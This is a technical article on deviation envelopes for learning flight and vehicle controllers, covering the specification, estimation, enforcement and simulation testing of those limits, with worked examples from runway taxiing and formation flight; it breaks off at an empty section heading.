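# Deviation Envelopes for Learning Control Systems: Setting, Testing, Enforcing and Widening the Limits of Acceptable Behaviour

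## Learning controllers and the limits set around them

A deviation envelope is a bounded region around the state that a control system should hold. Within it, a controller that has learned its behaviour from data may issue any command, but a separate mechanism stops or overrides the controller at the edge. Engineers use envelopes when they cannot check in advance everything a controller will do. Envelopes also apply to vehicles and industrial plant, but most of the practice comes from aviation, where the word "envelope" dates from early test flight.

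### The feedback loop

A car's cruise control is the everyday example, which *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) takes from a standard control textbook. The driver sets a speed, which is the desired state, also called the reference. A sensor measures the actual speed. The controller, a small program, computes a throttle setting from the difference between the actual and desired states. This difference is the deviation, which many texts call the error. An actuator then moves the throttle, the car speeds up or slows down, and the sensor measures again. The machine under control, here the car, is called the plant.

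The textbook's numbers show how much the loop achieves. Let $r$ be the set speed in miles per hour, $y$ the actual speed and $w$ the slope of the road in per cent. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each per cent of slope takes off 5. A controller without a sensor can only set the throttle to $r/10$ and hope:

$$y = 10\left(\frac{r}{10} - 0.5w\right) = r - 5w$$

A one per cent hill then costs 5 mph, and nothing in the system corrects it. With feedback, the controller multiplies the deviation by 100 and uses the result as the throttle setting:

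$$y = 10\left(100(r - y) - 0.5w\right), \quad\text{so}\quad y = \frac{1000r - 5w}{1001}$$

At a set speed of 60 mph on the same hill, the car now does about 59.94 mph, and the hill accounts for only 0.005 mph of the shortfall. Feedback also reduces the effect of errors in the model of the car. If a degree of throttle adds 5 mph instead of 10, as it might with a heavy trailer, the controller without a sensor delivers 30 mph on a flat road, while the one with feedback still delivers 59.88 mph.

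Much of classical control engineering consists of proving how much error a controller can tolerate. The computer scientist John Rushby describes how this is done for aircraft in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. Designers build the controller against a mathematical model of the aeroplane and prove that it brings the deviation smoothly to zero. Dents, paint, dirt and the distribution of weight make each airframe differ from the model, so the designers also show that the proof still holds with errors of that size. They then check that the software implements exactly the algorithm they analysed, and validate the whole system in flight.

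### Kinds of learning controller

One fixed design rarely suits an aircraft that is low, slow and heavy at take-off and high, fast and light hours later. The conventional remedy is gain scheduling. Engineers work out many sets of gains (multipliers like the 100 above), store them in a table, and let the flight computer pick a set by airspeed, altitude and configuration. Rushby counts as many as 30 schedules on some aircraft, each of which needs its own certification. Sources differ on whether gain scheduling counts as adaptation. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) calls it partial adaptation. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), excludes it because an analyst fixed every number in the table beforehand. The study defines an adaptive system as one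 that changes its behaviour through active feedback, measuring its own performance and revising its parameters accordingly.

Adaptive controllers in this stricter sense tune themselves in operation. A second component works alongside the ordinary controller, commonly in one of two arrangements. In the direct arrangement, a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable weights) adds a correction to the controller's command. In the indirect arrangement, an estimator keeps refitting a model of the aircraft to flight data, and the controller computes its commands from the latest version of the model. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with an adaptive neural network on board. One aim was to let the pilot use normal control inputs after the aircraft lost the use of some control surfaces.

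Jacklin notes that these systems need deviation in order to learn. Once the controller has brought the deviation close to zero, the signal that drives the learning disappears, and an estimator starts fitting sensor noise. An envelope of zero width would therefore leave the controller nothing to learn from, even if a machine could stay within it. Engineers can inject a small continuous disturbance, which improves the learning but worsens the control, or they can switch learning off whenever the deviation is small. Raising the learning rate often causes high-frequency oscillation.

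Other learning controllers do all their learning before deployment. Engineers train a neural network on examples of inputs and the outputs they want, then fix the weights. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that this spares designers from deriving a physical model, which may be prohibitively hard for a complicated process. But the trained network's structure bears little or no resemblance to the process it imitates, so reviewers can't rely on tracing weights back to requirements. Any intended behaviour missing from the training data may also be missing from the controller.

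A network can also go on learning after it enters service. Wilkinson and colleagues call such a system fully adaptive if it learns continuously and partially adaptive if it learns periodically.

Practitioners have not agreed on terms for this division, as the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes in a footnote. The roadmap uses "learned" and "learning" AI. Some experts prefer "off-line" and "on-line" learning, which the agency avoided because readers might take "on-line" to mean connected to the Internet. In plainer terms, a frozen controller no longer changes once it is approved, while a continuing one still changes in service. The distinction depends on when the controller changes, not on the technique it uses. An adaptive controller is frozen if engineers disable its tuning after the test flights, and a network that they retrain on the ground every few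 months and reload is frozen only between updates.

Whether a controller keeps learning in service matters more for assurance than the choice of algorithm. A frozen controller is the same in flight as it was when engineers tested it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that when learning continues, nobody can predict the system's performance without knowing its learning history. For example, two initially identical aircraft that fly different routes for a year will end up with different controllers.

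### Evolving functionality

Engineers usually assure a safety-critical system by specifying what it must do, building it, and showing before it enters service that it does this and nothing harmful. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda that grew out of a British workshop on autonomous systems, explains why this method fails for systems with "evolving functionality", the ability to adapt and change in function over time. Conventional processes fix complete, precise requirements before operation begins, then move in one direction through design and implementation to testing and deployment. A system that learns from experience develops far more iteratively, and partly after deployment. The paper reviews standards for airborne software and unmanned aircraft, including DO-178C, the main standard for civil aircraft software, and finds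 none that covers the learning systems then in development for drones. It concludes that assurance has to extend past design time, with certification continuing while the system runs.

Jacklin had earlier found the same problem in individual requirements. An engineer can require a numerical stability margin of a classical controller and measure it, but he writes that the requirements for an adaptive controller are "only notionally known". This seems hard to avoid when the controller should save an aircraft from damage nobody has listed. Verification is also harder because, as Rushby observes, engineers cannot prove stability against a model in advance if the system only learns the model in flight. As a historical reason for caution, he cites the crash of an X-15 rocket plane that killed its pilot, which he attributes to adaptive control.

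Bounding the behaviour gets round much of this by changing what the specification is about. Write $x(t)$ for the actual state at time $t$, $r(t)$ for the desired state and $E$ for the envelope. The requirement becomes

$$x(t) - r(t) \in E \quad \text{throughout operation.}$$

The requirement includes none of the learning controller's gains or weights, so it stays the same when the controller changes. Engineers have to show that the protection holds whatever command arrives, instead of predicting each command, and that is a claim about simpler components that do not learn. Rushby compares the boundary to a guardrail. An untrusted controller operates inside it, and a certified controller takes over when the system reaches it, an arrangement now known as run-time assurance. He finds the economics attractive because the certified controllers "merely need to be safe, not good", so designers could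 manage with far fewer gain schedules. Ladkin's analysis of the loop shows that any safety function must sit between the controller and the actuators, because a wrong actuator command from an adaptive controller directly alters the vehicle's motion.

Bounding the controller is only a partial answer, because it copes much better with changes in the controller than with changes in the plant. Rushby gives the example of a damaged aircraft. The certified controller was designed for an intact one, so he would remove the guardrail and let the adaptive controller do what it can. But something or someone must decide when to remove it, and he thinks an automatic switch would be impossible to certify and expects that pilots would never use a manual one. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that requirements and operating environments also drift over a system's lifetime. An envelope that was right for last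 year's traffic may be wrong for this year's, and keeping the controller within that envelope does not correct it.

### The flight envelope and its protection

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and load factors at which an aircraft can fly. Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, expressed in g. On a chart of speed against altitude, the envelope looks like an upside-down U. The left side is the stall speed, below which the wings cannot hold the aircraft up. The right side is the highest speed the aircraft can sustain in level flight, and the top is the altitude where the air becomes too thin for it to climb further.

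Flight testers use the phrase differently, to mean the part of the design's calculated capability that they have already demonstrated in flight. An aircraft may be able to fly beyond this boundary, but nobody has shown it yet. The testers' sense is the one that carries over to learning controllers, because this kind of boundary is based on evidence and can move when more evidence comes in.

Flight envelope protection makes the control system act to keep the aircraft within its limits. It became practical with fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers translate the pilot's stick movements into control-surface movements and can alter the commands. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full protection, and its limits are hard. In normal operation the computers hold the load factor between −1 g and 2.5 g with the wing's high-lift devices retracted, and they also limit pitch, bank, speed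 and angle of attack. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft goes to the limit and stays there. The crew can exceed the limits only by switching the system to a different control mode. Boeing gave the 777 soft limits. As the aircraft nears the boundary, motors push back on the controls with increasing force, but a pilot who is sure of the need can overpower them.

There are arguments for both designs. A hard limit lets the pilot respond to a collision warning immediately and with full force. Without one, he would have to increase the load gradually towards a level that few airline pilots have ever felt. When US Airways Flight 1549 came down on the Hudson River in 2009 without engine power, the captain could hold the stick fully back without risk of a stall. Defenders of the pilot's override point to China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 whose crew pulled out of a near-vertical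 dive in 1985 at an estimated 5.5 g. This was more than twice the design limit and damaged the tail, but a hard limit would have prevented the manoeuvre. Airbus replied that its protection would have kept the aircraft out of the dive. That may well be true, but it does not settle what a crew should be able to do once they are in one.

Protection also depends on accurate sensors. On Air France Flight 447, in 2009, the speed readings disagreed, probably because ice had blocked the probes. The computers switched to a mode without stall protection, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, bad sensor data instead triggered MCAS, an automatic function that pushes the nose down, when it wasn't needed. These false activations drove two airliners into dives in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

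The dispute over hard and soft limits matters much less when a learning controller replaces the pilot. The argument for an override is that a pilot can use judgement in situations the designers did not foresee, but those are the situations in which a trained network deserves the least trust. The network's limits should be hard, and only a person should be able to override them. The lesson about sensors applies fully to learning controllers too.

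Learning has also begun to be used to enforce the limits. In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem (2026) argue that designers rely on conservative assumptions and purpose-built protection logic to keep aircraft in regions where the dynamics are close to linear, and that this is slow and expensive to develop. They propose a protection technique that borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward.

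### Terms in use

"Deviation envelope" is not a standardised term. Its nearest relatives overlap, and writers do not always keep them apart:

- A flight envelope bounds the state itself, whereas a deviation envelope bounds the distance from a desired state. An airliner can be in the middle of its flight envelope and half a kilometre off its course.
- "Safe set" is the mathematicians' term, for a set of states that satisfy the safety constraints. Often they also require that a controller be able to keep the system in the set indefinitely.
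- "Safety envelope" is looser and can mean either of the above. Rushby's "protection envelope" is the region that a certified controller guards.
- "Operating envelope", or "operational envelope" in Ladkin's paper, usually covers the conditions in which the system has to work, including weather and other inputs that no controller can influence. In automated driving the related term is "operational design domain".

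The last of these causes the most confusion, because a system can be inside its operating envelope and outside its deviation envelope at the same time. For example, an aircraft on the ground can be heading for the grass in good weather.

Engineers specify a deviation envelope by working back from the hazard limit, the boundary beyond which harm can occur, such as the edge of a runway. They test the controller against the envelope and build the protection that enforces it in service. The first certified envelope is tight because nobody has much experience of the controller in use yet. Operating records can later justify a wider envelope if the regulator accepts the evidence.

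## Specifying the envelope

An engineer can bound a learning controller's learned parameters, its commands or the state of the system it controls. The requirement $x(t) - r(t) \in E$ bounds the state because this avoids difficulties that arise when bounding parameters or commands.

### Parameters, commands or state

*SACS* (Hauge and Stølen, 2011) presents a pattern language, a linked set of reusable solutions, that helps engineers compare designs for safe adaptive control software. Designers can constrain the adaptation mechanism, let it adapt freely but check each adaptation before committing it, or restrict the operational states in which the adaptive controller has control. The first two options bound the learned parameters, and the third bounds the state. Designers can also bound the commands.

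Bounding the parameters works when there are few of them. An engineer could let a cruise control tune its gain anywhere between 50 and 200 and analyse the whole range before the car leaves the factory. A neural network may have thousands of weights, and nobody can say which combinations are safe, because individual weights don't correspond to requirements. Checking each adaptation is no easier. In *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software*, a companion paper, Hauge and Stølen explain that designers must show that the system is still safe after every pass through the adaptation loop. A controller that adapts several times a second would need a new safety argument each time.

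Limits on commands are simple and common, and they stop a controller from driving an actuator further or faster than it can go. But a limit on each command does little to restrict the combined effect of many commands. Steering that moves an aircraft sideways at 0.1 m/s would pass any sensible command limit, yet after 100 seconds the aircraft would be 10 m off its line. A tight limit can also do harm, since recovery may require the largest possible command. Whether a command is safe depends on the state in which the controller issues it, which is the principle behind safety filters.

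That leaves the state, which is also where the harm occurs. Hauge and Stølen describe a design they call Trusted Backup, in which an adaptive and a conventional controller run in parallel. A monitor watches the adaptive controller for anomalies. A switch selects the conventional controller unless there are no anomalies and the system is in a state where the adaptive controller "may not cause harm". Specifying an envelope means defining those states, which the design leaves open. Hauge and Stølen also warn that if designers introduce adaptation to improve performance, they cannot argue that it improves safety, only that the risk remains acceptable or that the constraints hold.

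### From hazards to limits

The limits come from a hazard analysis. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a hypothetical flight test, nicknamed "Have Leash", in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Run-time assurance keeps the wingman clear of the lead and inside the test range, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

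The method starts from losses and works back to constraints. Hobbs and colleagues list five accidents: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. They then identify six hazards that could lead to these accidents. The aircraft may come too close to another aircraft or to terrain, lose control, leave the allowed airspace, manoeuvre violently enough to hurt the pilot or break something, lose its test data, or fail to carry out the planned operations. They then restate each hazard as a safety constraint that rules it out, such as "Aircraft shall not depart the allowable airspace".

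A monitor needs an inequality, and some constraints turn into one more easily than others. For separation, the paper uses

$$\varphi(x) = d(x) - \varrho_c \ge 0,$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance between the two aircraft and $\varrho_c$ is the minimum safe separation. The airspace constraint becomes a geofence, a boundary on the map. "Maintain control" is harder because it describes an outcome and not a quantity. The nearest thing to numbers for it is the set of safety trips on the proposed test aircraft, either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet. These trips return control to the safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds a limit on variables such as angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factor, roll rate or the deflection of a control surface. They enclose a region smaller than the aircraft's full flight envelope, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The hazards about test data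 and planned operations don't correspond to any region of states, so they need requirements of another kind.

Some constraints make poor hard limits. The wingman should stay 50 feet away from the path the lead has flown over the previous 60 seconds, to avoid its jet wash. Passing through the wash quickly may do no harm, but loitering there wears out the aircraft and can lead to loss of control. Likewise, the safety pilot can sometimes lose sight of the lead for a few seconds without danger. A region of states cannot express such limits on duration unless the designers add a timer to the state. Hobbs and colleagues call these soft safety constraints and use them to train the network towards safer behaviour instead of enforcing them in flight. Other soft constraints require the wingman to keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail when within 500 feet of the lead, and to close at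 under 10 feet per second between 300 and 100 feet.

The envelope depends on the assumptions made in the analysis. The lead aircraft has to fly pre-planned manoeuvres and deviate from them only by a bounded amount. The flights take place by day, in good visibility and away from other traffic, and the crews have to notice if conditions stray outside the plan. The same envelope may be unsafe if the lead flies erratically. The method establishes that a minimum separation must exist but doesn't supply the numbers, so somebody still has to choose $\varrho_c$.

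### A formal definition

A common way to write a deviation envelope is

$$E = \{\, x - x^* \;:\; \lVert W(x - x^*) \rVert \le \rho \,\}.$$

Here $x$ and $x^*$ are the actual and desired states at a given moment, written $x(t)$ and $r(t)$ in the requirement above. Each is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The matrix $W$ puts the components of the deviation on a common scale, because metres and metres per second cannot be added. The double bars are a norm, which turns the scaled list into a single size, and $\rho$ is the largest size allowed.

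Take an aircraft taxiing along a runway. Let $y$ be its distance from the centreline in metres and $v$ its sideways drift away from the centreline in metres per second. The desired state is zero for both. Suppose the designers judge an offset of 6 m without drift to be as serious as a drift of 2 m/s on the centreline. Then $W$ divides $y$ by 6 and $v$ by 2. With $\rho = 1$ and the ordinary Euclidean norm, the envelope is

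$$\left(\frac{y}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{v}{2}\right)^2 \le 1.$$

The envelope is an ellipse. An aircraft 3 m from the centreline may drift outward at up to 1.73 m/s, and one 6 m out may not drift at all. If the designers instead use the larger of the two scaled components as the norm, the envelope becomes a rectangle with separate limits of 6 m and 2 m/s. Separate limits are easier to explain and monitor, but they let the aircraft reach both limits at once.

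In this notation, $W$ sets the shape of the envelope and $\rho$ its size. The envelope is symmetric whatever their values, which can be restrictive. Suppose the wingman's assigned place is a distance $\varrho_r$ from the lead at the same altitude. The wingman can deviate towards the lead by at most $\varrho_r - \varrho_c$ before it breaks the separation limit, but it can safely deviate much further in the other direction. A symmetric envelope has to use the smaller distance on both sides. Designers who need the extra room write separate inequalities for each direction.

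### Why the envelope must lie inside the recoverable set

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. Using it as the envelope would be unsafe, because a system can satisfy every constraint now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman at exactly the minimum separation from the lead but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

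The envelope therefore has to lie inside the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system within the hazard limit. Write $C$ for the constraint set, $R$ for the recoverable set and $x^* + E$ for the envelope placed around the desired state. The condition is

$$x^* + E \;\subseteq\; R \;\subseteq\; C,$$

and it has to hold for every desired state the system will use. If the aircraft's assigned path runs 3 m to the right of the centreline, the right-hand edge of the runway is 3 m closer, and an envelope that was safe around the centreline may no longer be.

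The safe set in the Have Leash analysis is closely related to the recoverable set $R$. It contains the states from which some permissible control law can satisfy the constraints from then on, whereas $R$ contains only those from which the particular backup controller on board can do so. Backup controllers are simple by design and won't always find the best way to recover, so $R$ may be smaller than the safe set.

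The taxiing aircraft shows how this works in numbers (which are invented, and treat the aircraft as a point instead of measuring to its outer wheel). The runway edge, which is the hazard limit, is 10 m from the centreline. The aircraft is drifting outward at 2 m/s, and its backup controller can decelerate the drift at $a = 1$ m/s². Before the drift stops, the aircraft moves a further

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} = 2 \text{ m}.$$

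The state is recoverable only up to 8 m from the centreline. At 9 m the aircraft is still on the runway and has broken no limit, but even if the backup controller acts at once, it will come to rest at 11 m, in the grass. In general, an outward drift is recoverable if

$$y + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 10.$$

The bound moves inward as the drift gets faster:

| Outward drift (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Furthest recoverable offset (m) |
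|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |

Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. Above about 4.5 m/s, the backup controller cannot keep the aircraft on the runway even if it starts on the centreline. The limit also depends on the deceleration the backup controller can achieve. If a wet surface halves this to 0.5 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 4 m and the limit moves from 8 m to 6 m.

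The ellipse from the previous example fits well inside this set, and from anywhere in the ellipse the aircraft can stop within 6 m of the centreline. As $\rho$ increases, the ellipse grows until it touches the boundary of the recoverable set at $\rho \approx 1.66$, where the aircraft is 9 m from the centreline and drifting at 1.41 m/s. The rectangle touches the boundary at only $\rho \approx 1.19$, because its corner combines the largest offset (7.2 m) with the fastest drift (2.4 m/s). An aircraft that isn't drifting could therefore be almost 10 m from the centreline under the largest ellipse, but only 7.2 m under the largest rectangle. A designer should choose an envelope smaller than either maximum to leave a margin for delay and error, because the calculation assumes instant detection and immediate full deceleration.

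Being recoverable also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays inside its envelope while the backup controller is working. If the only limit is an offset of 8 m and the aircraft reaches it at 2 m/s, it goes on to 10 m before it stops. That is within the hazard limit but 2 m outside the envelope. To find out whether an envelope has this problem, define a function that is positive inside the envelope and zero on its edge. For the ellipse with $\rho = 1$, this is

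$$h = 1 - \left(\frac{y}{6}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{v}{2}\right)^2.$$

While the backup controller slows the drift at 1 m/s², $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h = v\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{y}{18}\right).$$

For an outward drift, this is positive as long as $y$ is less than 9 m. The ellipse extends only to 6 m, so the state moves inward as soon as the backup controller takes over. Hobbs and colleagues use the same test, Nagumo's condition, which requires that $h$ never decrease on the boundary.

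### Estimating limits from data

The recoverable set of the taxiing aircraft can be written as a one-line formula because the aircraft's dynamics are very simple. There is no such formula for a manoeuvring fighter, so engineers have to estimate its limits from simulations or recorded flights.

Yin (2018), in *Envelope Estimation and Protection of Innovative Control Effectors (ICE) Aircraft*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, starts from the trim set $K$, the steady flight conditions that the aircraft can hold indefinitely. The forward reachable set contains every state the aircraft can get to from $K$ within a time $T_f$. The backward reachable set contains every state from which it can get back to $K$ within the same time. The envelope is their overlap:

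$$R_f(T_f, K) \cap R_b(T_f, K).$$

The backward set serves much the same purpose as the recoverable set, except that the aircraft has to return to steady flight instead of staying within a hazard limit.

Established methods compute these sets by solving equations on a grid, and the computation required grows very rapidly with the number of state variables. Yin found no earlier implementation with more than four. The thesis replaces the grid with random simulation. Each run starts from a random steady condition. At every time step, it picks a new random direction and sets the controls to the extremes that move the aircraft hardest in that direction. After 1.5 seconds, the program records the aircraft's state. Time-reversed runs supply the backward set. A smoothing step turns the 10,000 recorded end points into a density for each set. The product of the two densities, scaled so that its peak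 is 1, gives every state a grade between 0 and 1.

This produced a database in seven variables for a simulated tailless fighter: altitude, speed, angle of attack, sideslip and three rotation rates. By the thesis's formula, random simulation reduces the computation by a factor of about 3.56 per variable compared with a grid of 20 points in each dimension, or some 7,000 for seven variables at the same accuracy. As on the runway, the limits changed with speed. The range of angle of attack shrank as the aircraft flew faster, while the ranges of roll and yaw rate grew. In two violent test manoeuvres, the aircraft lost control without protection but stayed under control with protection based on the database.

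A grade measures how densely the simulated trajectories pass through a state, relative to the densest point. It is not the probability that the aircraft will recover from that state. One of the thesis's protection schemes cuts the envelope off at "three sigma", where the grade has fallen to about 0.01, but this does not mean that the aircraft recovers from such a state 99.7% of the time. Severe turbulence can enlarge the estimated envelope, even though designers would want tighter limits in rough air, because gusts sometimes push the aircraft in the same direction as the controls and spread the simulated trajectories further.

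The estimate is also only as accurate as the simulation model, and Yin could not compare it with the grid methods because none of them could handle a model this complex. The control inputs in the simulations do not respond to what the aircraft does. An unstable aircraft can rarely survive more than 1.5 seconds of such inputs, which is too short for altitude or speed to change much, so the protection leaves those two variables out. The method also shows only that some sequence of inputs leads back to steady flight, not that the backup controller would find it.

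All of these limits assume that the monitor has an accurate estimate of the state, and the Air France and 737 MAX accidents showed what can happen when it doesn't. *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, by Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues, uses "safety envelope" for a region of sensor readings that a program can classify reliably. This envelope limits which readings a monitor should rely on, rather than what a controller may do, so the monitor has to apply it before comparing a deviation with any limit.

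Their example is stall detection on a small experimental wing with vibration sensors in its skin. Wind-tunnel runs at 266 combinations of airspeed and angle of attack recorded the energy of the vibration in one-second windows. For each combination $\theta$, the readings followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$. Fluid-dynamics simulations, which agreed with force measurements in the tunnel, established which combinations were stalled. A reading $s$ then has to pass two tests. It is $z$-predictable if it lies close enough to what the model would produce in at least one flight state:

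$$\mu_\theta - z\sigma_\theta < s < \mu_\theta + z\sigma_\theta \quad \text{for some } \theta.$$

It is $\tau$-confident if the probability of stall, given the reading, is either at least $\tau$ or at most $1 - \tau$. The formula for this probability is

$$P(\text{stall} \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{\theta \text{ stalled}} p_\theta(s)}{\sum_{\text{all } \theta} p_\theta(s)},$$

where $p_\theta(s)$ is the density of the reading in flight state $\theta$. The envelope contains the readings that pass both tests. For anything else, the answer is "uncertain". A larger $z$ admits more unusual readings and widens the envelope. A larger $\tau$ demands more certainty and shrinks it, and at $\tau = 1$ nothing is left.

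Cruz-Camacho and colleagues checked their proofs with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but the proofs hold only if their statistical assumptions do. One assumption is that the readings are normally distributed. Another is that every flight state is equally likely, which is untrue of real flying. Suppose a reading is 19 times as likely in a stall as out of one. The probability of stall given that reading is 95% if the wing is stalled half the time, but about 16% if it is stalled 1% of the time. The general version of the definition lets designers enter realistic frequencies, if they know them. The tests also miss a faulty sensor whose false readings look plausible.

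Antonakis and Kraïem, at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, go further and do without explicit limits. Their program fits a neural network to recorded flights so that it predicts how the aircraft will respond to the controls. The program also estimates how uncertain the network's parameters make each prediction. This uncertainty is small where there are plenty of data and grows quickly outside them. The protection treats a state $x$ as admissible if

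$$S^* - S(x) \succeq 0,$$

where $S(x)$ is the covariance matrix of the predictions at $x$ (a measure of their spread) and $S^*$ is a reference matrix, set at ten times the covariance over the training data. The symbol $\succeq 0$ means that the spread at $x$ may not exceed the reference in any direction. Ten times a second, the program looks four seconds ahead and adds a correction to the pilot's commands if the aircraft is heading for a state where the predictions become unreliable. The multiple of ten is the only setting that determines where the boundary lies, and the results were not very sensitive to it.

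The network learned from just over six minutes of piloted simulator flight. In three aggressive test sequences, the unprotected aircraft stalled and reached angles of attack up to 50 degrees. With the protection on, both angle of attack and sideslip stayed below 15 degrees. In a fourth, gentle sequence, the protection hardly interfered. These are good results for a method with no hand-set limit on angle of attack, but four simulated sequences are very few, and Antonakis and Kraïem left formal validation of stability for later work.

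The larger problem is that the method treats familiar states as safe. The training flights included deliberate stalls, with angles of attack above 100 degrees. The protection still kept the aircraft out of stalls, probably because stalled flight is erratic and six minutes of flight contain little of it. If a test team added hours of stall data, predictions of stalled flight would improve and the boundary could move outward to include it. The uncertainty of a flight model also does not reflect hazards outside the aircraft. Apart from the effect of jet wash, a model of how the wingman flies has the same uncertainty whether the lead is 10 m or a kilometre away, so the minimum separation still has to come from the hazard analysis.

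## Testing a controller against the envelope

Engineers have to test a learning controller even when a backup can take over at the edge of the envelope. Each takeover interrupts the operation and depends on a monitor and a backup controller that may fail, so a learning controller that often reaches its limits is of little use. Tests show how often it would reach them and under which conditions.

### Closed-loop behaviour and test-set accuracy

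The envelope requirement applies to the closed loop, meaning the controller, the plant and the environment together. Let $x_0$ be the state in which a run starts and $w$ the conditions during the run, such as wind and light. If the envelope has a single limit $\theta$ on the size of the deviation, the result of a run of length $T$ is its largest deviation:

$$M(x_0, w) = \max_{0 \le t \le T} \lVert x(t) - r(t) \rVert.$$

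The controller passes if $M(x_0, w) < \theta$ for every permitted start and every permitted condition. One simulation run gives $M$ at one point, and simulation testing methods differ mainly in how they choose the points.

Developers usually judge a neural network by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples that they kept out of training. If the network reads an aircraft's position from camera images, its accuracy might be the average difference between the reported and true positions. Two networks with the same accuracy can steer an aircraft very differently. Suppose that at each step the aircraft corrects a tenth of the offset that the network reports:

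$$y_{k+1} = y_k - 0.1\,(y_k + e_k),$$

where $y_k$ is the true offset from the centreline in metres and $e_k$ is the network's error. If the error is always +1 m, the aircraft settles 1 m to the other side of the centreline. If the error alternates between +1 m and −1 m, the aircraft wobbles by about 5 cm. The average size of the error is 1 m in both cases.

In a closed loop, the network's output also affects which images it sees next. If the aircraft drifts to one side, the network receives views that may be rare in a test set drawn from ordinary taxiing. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), found such a gap in the training data for a taxiing network. All the recorded runs began at the start of the runway and followed a normal path, so the data did not cover an aircraft that enters halfway along. They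 also compared two networks on their own and in the loop. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. In the loop, both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller was robust enough to tolerate their errors. Sharifi (2024), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, also addresses the difference between component and system performance, proposing a method for finding the "hazard boundary" of a learned component within its system.

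Most of this testing takes place in simulation. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005), rank simulators from a linear model on a desktop computer up to rigs that include the real flight computer or a whole aircraft on the ground. They advise engineers to use the cheapest simulator as much as possible and to check its results against more realistic ones. Some failures need a more realistic simulator from the start. For example, a linear model cannot represent a stuck rudder, because the failure adds a constant push to one side. Testing on the real flight computer matters because computers differ in their numerical routines and exception handling.

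### Monte Carlo simulation

In Monte Carlo simulation, engineers give each uncertain quantity a range or a probability distribution, run the simulator many times with different values, and estimate the failure rate from the number of runs that leave the envelope.

Jacklin describes a test method, common in 2008, that tries every combination of a few values for each parameter. Three parameters with five values each need $5^3 = 125$ runs. (His paper gives 243, which is $3^5$.) Ten such parameters need almost 9.8 million runs. A simulated taxi run takes about three minutes in He and Schumann's set-up, so 9.8 million runs would take one simulator about 56 years. Engineers can use fewer values, but Jacklin objects that this leaves large parts of the state space unexplored, which he thinks a certification authority would not accept.

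Random sampling avoids the explosion. If a fraction $p$ of all possible runs would fail, the estimate from $n$ random runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

however many parameters there are. With $p = 0.5$ and 100 runs, this is 5 percentage points. Rare failures are the weak spot. If one run in 10,000 fails, a campaign of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all, and a later section gives the formula for what such a clean record proves. Jacklin notes that certification often calls for failure rates below one in a billion for a single system without redundancy. Simulation at three minutes a run cannot demonstrate that by counting.

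The estimate also depends on the assumed distributions. If engineers sample most of their winds from calm days, the estimated failure rate will mostly reflect calm conditions. Jacklin notes that probabilistic analysis can help designers pick the most robust controller, but that flight safety also requires stability in the corner cases.

### Directed search for violations

A directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next. Each run is scored by how close it came to failure, and a natural choice of score is the distance left to the limit, $\theta - M(x_0, w)$. An optimisation program then searches for the starting state and conditions that minimise the score. A negative score means that the run left the envelope. Such a run is a counterexample, which engineers can replay and study. Computer scientists call this search for counterexamples falsification.

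NASA built tools of this kind for adaptive flight control. RASCLE, as Jacklin and colleagues describe it, connects to an existing simulation and works out which changes in the uncertain parameters reduce stability fastest. It then follows that direction to find unstable regions in as few runs as possible. Another tool, the Automated Neural Flight Controller Test, scores each run by how badly it violates the engineer's criteria and can use a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate the most promising test cases. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* applies the same idea to an experimental Boeing system in which a network follows the runway centreline. Its toolkit, VerifAI, supports falsification, debugging and retraining, so the failures it finds can also help to improve the network. Retraining produces a different controller, so the old test results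 don't automatically apply to it.

A search that finds no counterexamples is weak evidence that the controller stays within the envelope, because a gradient method such as RASCLE's can settle in a local minimum and miss a lower one elsewhere. The number of counterexamples also does not indicate the failure rate in service, because the search is designed to find failures. These limitations hardly matter to a designer who wants to fix the controller, but they make the search less useful to an engineer who has to say how safe it is.

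### Mapping the boundary of safe starts

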